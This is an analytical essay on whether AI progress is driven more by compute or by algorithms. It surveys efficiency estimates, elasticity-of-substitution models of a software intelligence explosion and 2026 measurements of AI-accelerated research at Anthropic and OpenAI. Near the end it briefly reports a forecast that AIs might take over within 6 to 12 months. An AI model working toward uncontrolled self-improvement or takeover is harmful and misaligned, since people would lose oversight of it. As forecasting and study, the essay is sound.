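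Defenders of the hardware-limited view can answer that the final training run is the wrong thing to count. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If researchers find better methods by running experiments, compute can limit how fast they find them. That may be true, but it is a different argument from the one about scaling laws, which measure what compute does in a training run and don't measure how experiments lead to ideas.

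Reasoning training also soon became expensive. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, compute for it could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $2 billion in a year. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives the number of chips but not the total compute. If each chip averaged 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a third of an H100's peak speed, for a hundred days, the run took 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times as much as GPT-4. Newer chips would raise this estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research as well as large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

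### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to confirm that pretraining, the first stage of training, still has room to improve.

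The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in the earlier part of the graph, GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years before. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Tracking pretraining alone would not have revealed this progress.

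Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the sudden bend in the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The graph also plots loss against date, so it cannot show whether larger runs or better training methods caused the improvement. A lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful model. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and kept using a rival's model for most of his work.

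Sometimes the effects of more compute and better methods cannot be separated, even in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help only in large runs. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab with few chips could test the idea, see little benefit and drop it. Compute sets the timing of such improvements, because nobody can recognise their value without enough compute for a large run.

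### When researchers grow as fast as compute

Sutton does not think scaling up language models is enough. He told Patel that they are an ambiguous case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also learn from enormous amounts of human knowledge. He thinks they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and have no goal that would define a right answer. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as AlphaGo Zero overtook programs trained on human games.

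Patel asked why a model could not start with human text and then learn from experience, and mentioned the Olympiad gold medals. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules than to learning about the world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake, but said that in practice it always had been, because researchers get locked into it. So far Patel's route has worked better, since the strongest models of 2026 combine pretraining on text with reinforcement learning. But Sutton, who made the best-known argument for compute, thinks an insight is missing, and if he is right, the field still lacks an important method.

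Patel also asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI can do research. Methods that rely on human knowledge lose because compute grows exponentially and the supply of expert labour does not. With AI researchers, labour would grow along with compute. Sutton replied that the lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy. If the stock of chips stayed fixed while AI researchers became more productive, labour would become the faster-growing input, and the hand-tailored methods that have always lost to scale might become the best way to make progress.

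## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms?

To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, researchers choose a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and track how fast the least compute any training run used to reach it falls from year to year. The 44-fold improvement over seven years that Ngo mentioned to Yudkowsky came from OpenAI, which made this measurement for networks that classified pictures as well as AlexNet did. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

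### Software before deep learning

In 2013, MIRI published Yudkowsky's report on returns and Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which uses data to examine whether software improves smoothly or in jumps and how much of the improvement comes directly from large insights. The data cover machine learning and older kinds of software whose progress is easier to measure.

| Task | Rate of progress | Contribution of hardware |
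|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year | None, since the machines stayed the same |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Large speed-ups, in cases chosen after the fact | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
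| Planning problems (mixed integer programming) | Speed doubled every year | None, since the tests used modern machines |

Overall, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, and progress looked fairly smooth over several years. Grace warned that people tend to write histories of the algorithms that improved most, so she put more trust in competitions that set their problems in advance. The logic puzzles came from such a competition, and performance on them improved far more slowly than on the planning problems. Although the overall trend was smooth, progress varied widely between puzzles. After two years, some took almost as long to solve as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time.

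The clearest jump was in computer vision. In an email that Grace reprinted, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that AlexNet got 15% of the pictures wrong in 2012, when everyone else got 25% wrong. He said its makers used an old method with a few tricks. They had a very efficient program for graphics chips, which let them spend eight months trying variations.

After reading a draft of Grace's report, Hanson wrote in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that the similar rates of progress in hardware and algorithms were a coincidence that "cries out for explanation", because huge, tightly coordinated companies make chips while many "small artisans" who watch and copy each other make algorithms. This picture of algorithm research fits his view that progress is the sum of many small improvements, but the explanation he found most plausible is that better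 hardware drives progress in algorithms. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms and too little computing power to try most of them. Better machines let them try more, and some of the ideas turn out to beat the best existing method.

Hanson predicted from this that algorithms that run in parallel would keep improving while others slowed down, because chips were still doing more steps at once but were no longer getting much faster at doing one step after another. If parallel chips stopped improving too, he expected algorithms to do the same. He also thought self-improving algorithms would be less likely to make huge gains. Neural networks, which run in parallel, have kept improving, but they have also attracted far more researchers than other kinds of software.

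In a note added to the post, Hanson mentioned a second possibility, that people already know a better algorithm but need a bigger machine to benefit from it. He said little more about it, but it turned out to be the more important idea for language models.

### Language models since 2012

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the same period. Counting each tenfold gain equally, compute supplied about 62% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms about 38%.

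Predicting text is not the same as writing a program or solving a physics problem. Harder tests rarely last long enough to show a trend, because models approach full marks within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Models that took several of the same tests link the easy ones to the hard ones, much as a chess federation can rank two players who have never met but have opponents in common. The researchers then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F*:

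C = k · ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much ability increases with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Estimating *k* requires models that differ only in size, and three such families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series. Their average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep ability (*C*) the same as *b* rises, the log of compute (ln *F*) has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

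The best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year. On the same figures, better methods account for 0.3 of that, slightly more than half, and bigger training runs for the rest. This split is very uncertain, because methods contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year depending on the Llama family, or from under a fifth of the progress to about nine-tenths. If extra compute adds little ability, better methods have to explain most of the improvement. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. The researchers could not explain the gap, and though they were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, they had no strong reason to drop it.

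MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds still faster progress by measuring how much compute developers need to match an ability that somebody has already reached. For each of several levels on a combined index of tests, it fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line. On a weighted average of the lines, it falls about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months.

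Anson Ho, who led both of the studies named after him here, reviewed the literature on algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, including gains from the later stages of training. He added that this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Source | What it measures | Progress per year | Range |
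|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models, on many tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The models with the best methods for their size | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200×, around its own forecast of 20× |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |

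### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates partly measure different things. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation helps developers catch up with the larger model but not overtake it, and the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. MIRI's method counts imitations that take little compute as progress, so a high figure is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve on a fixed budget.

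Fitting trend lines through record-setting models is also a noisy way to measure algorithmic progress, because few models reach any given level of performance. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply an efficiency gain of about 244-million-fold per year, which is implausible.

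Statistical models have a different weakness. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption can badly bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also spend the most, the calculation credits compute with some of the gains from their methods. Compute gets too little credit if small teams have the best methods. According to Epoch AI, the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

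Training compute is a worse measure of cost for reasoning models, because they also use a lot of compute when they answer. A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the point of such estimates is to find out what people pay for a given benefit. A model that needs a tenth of the training compute but a hundred times the compute per answer may not be cheaper. Developers also tune models for popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

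Even by the low estimates, methods improve faster than chips, which improve by a factor of 1.4 a year under Moore's law. But a threefold yearly improvement differs greatly from a tenfold one, since over five years they compound to factors of 243 and 100,000.

### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. One explanation, which Beren Millidge argues for in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, is that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. He calls the term misleading because it covers all progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily, add text generated by other models, and pay data companies billions of dollars.

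In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from better training text with those from better model recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination with up to 10^19 FLOP each, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

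Multiplying those two gains gives a 44-fold improvement. But the 2025 recipe trained on the 2025 text was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe trained on the 2019 text, an improvement of 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying gains that were measured separately can therefore overstate the total.

The experiment probably understates what happened at leading companies. Patel and Han thought the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, since such runs tend to break down in ways that small ones do not. Small models may benefit more from clean text because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. Most of the collections were different selections from the same web archive, so developers cannot keep making this kind of gain indefinitely.

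### Gains that grow with the training run

MIT researchers have since measured the effect Hanson described in his added note, that some algorithms help only on bigger machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold figure by experiment. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes made since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

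They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text one word at a time. At small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Generous allowances for better data and other untested changes brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. At the compute budgets of 2017, when Google published the transformer, its advantage was about 77-fold. The researchers extended the trend to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and divided up the gains since 2012.

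| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, counting each tenfold gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

This result undermines the idea of a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The training budgets of notable models grow about fourfold a year. At that pace, a modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not grow.

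The split between compute and algorithms also depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose training runs grow from 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the better methods together are worth about 20-fold at the small scale and 3,360-fold at the large one. If developers switch to the new methods first and then scale up, algorithms get credit for about 13% of the growth in effective compute. If they scale up first and then switch, algorithms get about 37%. Both answers are correct because part of the gain comes only from using the new methods at large scale.

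At the small scale, algorithms improved 20-fold over about a decade, slightly less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. On a logarithmic scale, they contributed about 86% as much as hardware, well within the range Grace found for older software. Language models could therefore have progressed much faster because spending on them grew much faster.

The evidence for this comes from very small models. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend to about 100,000 times as much compute. An earlier version of the study extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and got a figure of more than 20,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far longer learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the study assumes.

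Steven Byrnes, who also doubts the high estimates, checks them differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 for about a six-hundredth of the original training cost. That is a 2.5-fold improvement a year over roughly seven years, and some of it came from cheaper chips. Threefold progress a year from methods alone would have cut the cost 2,200-fold. GPT-2 is small by today's standards, so this comparison misses any gains that appear only in large training runs.

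### How much computing an innovation takes

An improvement that works best in a huge training run might still have come from a small experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute it took to develop them. Among those that took substantial resources, the requirement doubled every year. But half of the 36 would still have been possible if developers had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips, which is a single server.

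Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is reasonable if the improvements are about equally valuable, but their value varies widely, so the half that needed little compute might account for much more or much less than half of the gains. The transformer supports Barnett's conclusion, since its first training run took little compute.

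Finding out whether an idea is good can take much more compute than coming up with it. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. The reverse also happens, as in Davidson's example of a design that barely helps in small runs. Barnett's list contains only improvements that two successful developers adopted, and somebody had to test them in large models to know that they belonged on it.

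DeepSeek's record is mixed evidence. Export controls limited the company's access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Better methods made up for a large shortage of hardware. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so a company with only a few servers could not have repeated the result.

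### Large steps and small ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much progress comes from a few broad insights. Outside AI, algorithms have improved very unevenly. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) found that about half of 113 algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways.

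Algorithmic progress in language models looks even more lopsided. On the MIT figures, one design change, the transformer, accounts for most of the measured progress over a decade, and the many small changes that followed add up to very little. This is the strongest recent evidence for Yudkowsky's picture of insight. The transformer brought a 77-fold gain in 2017, about as much as three years' growth in training budgets. Christiano was therefore right, in 2021, that it mattered less than the growth in compute over the whole period, but a gain that large is hardly routine. It did not give Google a lasting lead, because Google published the design and every rival adopted it.

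Mixture-of-experts models fit Hanson's picture better, because developers improved them through years of adjustments to a basic idea from 1991. These models contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about a factor of two, based on other people's studies, and treat it as the same at every scale. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the gain may be greater in large models.

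Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a larger step. Epoch AI estimates that it improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, which is about a year and a half of growth in training budgets. Epoch AI thinks the training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, so this insight also depended on hardware progress.

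Even so, the step is hard to see in the overall trend. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that extending the trend from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, would have only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They also found that progress roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. But their method also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that did not contain one.

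## Can AI researchers accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips?

People invented reasoning models, which brought a large gain without larger training runs. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would make such discoveries themselves. Each discovery would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so progress would keep speeding up.

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected something like this acceleration from an AI rewriting its own code. On the hardware-limited view, AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips, because an idea about how to train a model is worth little until someone has tested it in an experiment. Economists have since turned much of the dispute into an argument about how easily research labour can replace compute.

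### Two inputs to research

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine to make an output. The one that writers on this question usually choose has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *R* is the yearly output of research, *L* is research labour from people or AI, and *E* is the compute available for experiments. Each is a multiple of its present value, and the two factors of ½ give labour and compute equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is close to zero, the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels. When *σ* is high, a laboratory short of chips can make up for it with more research labour.

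Suppose the chips stay fixed, so *E* is 1, while AI labour grows without limit. If the elasticity *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative and the labour term shrinks to zero. The speed of research can then never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present level, which is 2 times for *σ* = 0.5 and 512 times for *σ* = 0.9. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √L, which has no upper limit.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
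|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

The difference between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 0.9 matters more in practice than whether the elasticity is above or below 1, which people often argue about. At 0.9, even a million times as much labour would leave the speed-up far below its cap. It is also hard to use experience to tell the middle rows apart, since a laboratory with ten times its present labour would go 2.7 times as fast at 0.8 and 3.2 times as fast at 1. Equal weights on compute and labour are only a convention. If compute had a weight of one-fifth, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap the speed-up at 5 instead of 2.

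### How large does an experiment have to be?

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was the forerunner of these models. He started from Cotra's estimates of training compute and added equations in which AI gradually takes over research on chips and software. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

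Two years later, Davidson and Daniel Eth considered AI progress without hardware growth in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expected the chips used to train a leading model to be able to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. The first AI able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until better software reduced the compute they needed.

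As in Shulman's 2008 equation, progress then accelerates only if *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite in less than three months if *r* never fell.

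Forethought relied on estimates of *r* that Epoch AI had made for five kinds of software:

- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, measured by how much data it needs
- 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of planning with limited resources
- 0.8 for chess

Davidson and Eth gave the most weight to computer vision and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. But Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers, and compute for experiments was growing at the same time. If the extra compute contributed to progress, these figures are too high for a case where only labour grows. For example, if labour and compute had grown equally fast and the elasticity were 1, doubling labour alone would raise research output by a factor of only √2. The 1.4 for computer vision would become 0.7, and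 progress would slow down. So an explosion is not guaranteed even if the elasticity sets no cap on research output.

Davidson and Eth recognised that fixed compute limits the number of experiments, but answered that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need too. This is a strong reply, because if doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double and research output doubles whatever the elasticity is. The original *r* then applies again.

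The reply works only if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed quality, which take less and less compute to train. If they have to test ideas in runs as large as the biggest ones, and always use their efficiency gains to train more capable models, the same chips will run the same number of tests each year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured research compute as a simple total, they found that compute and labour are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. When they adjusted for the size of the leading models, the two were complements, with an elasticity below 1. The second result matches the objection that a commenter made to Greenblatt's imaginary slow company, but the data don't show which measure of compute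 is right. Four companies over a decade are also a small sample. Both inputs grew quickly throughout, and nobody has yet observed what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and compute does not.

Davidson and Eth also considered training time as an obstacle. If every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however many researchers it has. It could use a fourfold gain in efficiency to make the run four times shorter, but then the model would be no better than the last one.

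Phil Trammell of Epoch AI raised a further problem in a July 2026 report, "Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026). Growth models usually account for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of one-half, a thousand researchers get as much done as about 32 working without duplication.

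The NanoGPT speedrun is a small example of progress on fixed chips. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a set score as quickly as possible on a single server. The Decoder reports that METR found 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

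The speedrun supports Hanson's picture of many modest improvements, and it shows that software can improve a great deal on a fixed set of chips. It is weaker evidence about leading models, because a single server is enough to test every idea in the speedrun. METR had six AI models work on the already optimised program, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), by two METR researchers, compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. So far, agents have found the easier improvements.

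### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, code output per person had risen eightfold, and Claude's share of the code had been below 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code.

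Eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research. In a July note, METR (2026) treated coding and other research work as two inputs to a production function. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and now produce eight times as much, their overall output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. METR lowered this to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code, and warned that newer code might simply be longer.

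Anthropic later estimated how much of its research Claude "leads", which means doing most of the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic rated the work with its own models. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none autonomously.

AI does best on research tasks with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such optimisation problems, but often fail at complicated debugging.

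OpenAI said in September that it had built its "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes that, in OpenAI's own data, its models finished 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes without anyone stepping in. They reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the year so far.

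OpenAI's researchers have nonetheless greatly increased their use of AI. Typical daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing per researcher in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart Willison describes. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

All these figures come from companies that sell the models, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's (2026) controlled trial in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In a later trial, programmers from the first group were about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error included no effect, and many programmers left out the tasks that AI helps with most. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the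 possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it automates all of it.

Anthropic's public risk report of August estimated that AI had increased research speed by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

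METR then made the most independent measurement so far. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

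On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. With models from all developers included, progress was only 1.4 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

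Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR listed several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

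Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI speeds up research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The measured acceleration fits both views of compute. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. With equal weights, research labour must have become about three times as productive if the elasticity is 1, and nearly six times as productive if it is 0.5. The first figure is close to METR's estimate in July. Staff who use Anthropic's best internal model say that it makes them 12 times as productive, though METR treats this as very weak evidence. If the elasticity is 0.5,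 Anthropic has already had most of the acceleration it can get from AI labour, whereas if it is 1, Anthropic can expect much more. Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed during the year, so the measurement is not a direct test of a software intelligence explosion.

The report changed many people's forecasts. Greenblatt, who had guessed that fully automated research would go twenty times as fast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano called for a pause and said that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's view changed less than this suggests, since even the "slow" takeoff he described in 2021 ended in runaway growth.

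### Fifteen per cent or nine

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could accelerate with no growth in human labour or training compute. The nine economists include Whitfill, Wu and Trammell. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research is essentially *r*.
2. The response of research effort is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable.
3. The response of capability is how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

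The acceleration sustains itself only if the product is above 1.

The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability is about 6.5 on the index's scale, so the response of research effort has to be at least 1/6.5. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be, and they think it is getting stronger.

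The first quantity depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. The table shows the results of the same formula for other estimates of that rate, with everything else unchanged.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, the largest runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
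| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1 | 15% |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold progress a year, a 9% gain per point would already be enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. But if companies have increased the compute behind their AI researchers as fast as OpenAI says, research inputs have recently more than tripled each year, which lowers the return and raises the threshold. The formula shows which numbers to measure, but the current numbers are not enough to determine whether the industry has reached the threshold.

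A feedback loop that is strong enough today could also weaken. With equal weights on research labour and compute, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 1% increase in labour raises research output by 0.5% at first. After labour has grown tenfold on fixed chips, another 1% adds only 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such changes to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training has two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even an infinite improvement in that process would only halve the compute that training needs, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. AI might also improve rapidly at optimising programs without improving much at other valuable work.

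The limit on progress may be human labour instead of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as both making automated research more efficient and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share were a tenth and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, unlimited AI labour could speed up research at most tenfold. Any further acceleration would require shrinking the share. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so it covers only one way a software explosion could fail.

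Naam thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found. His best evidence is the contrast between tests and real research. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do programming tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability. Using the link between METR's results and the Epoch index, Naam estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should handle tasks of about four hours. On research tasks at OpenAI, the figure was only about 15 minutes, a sixteenth of that. He acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

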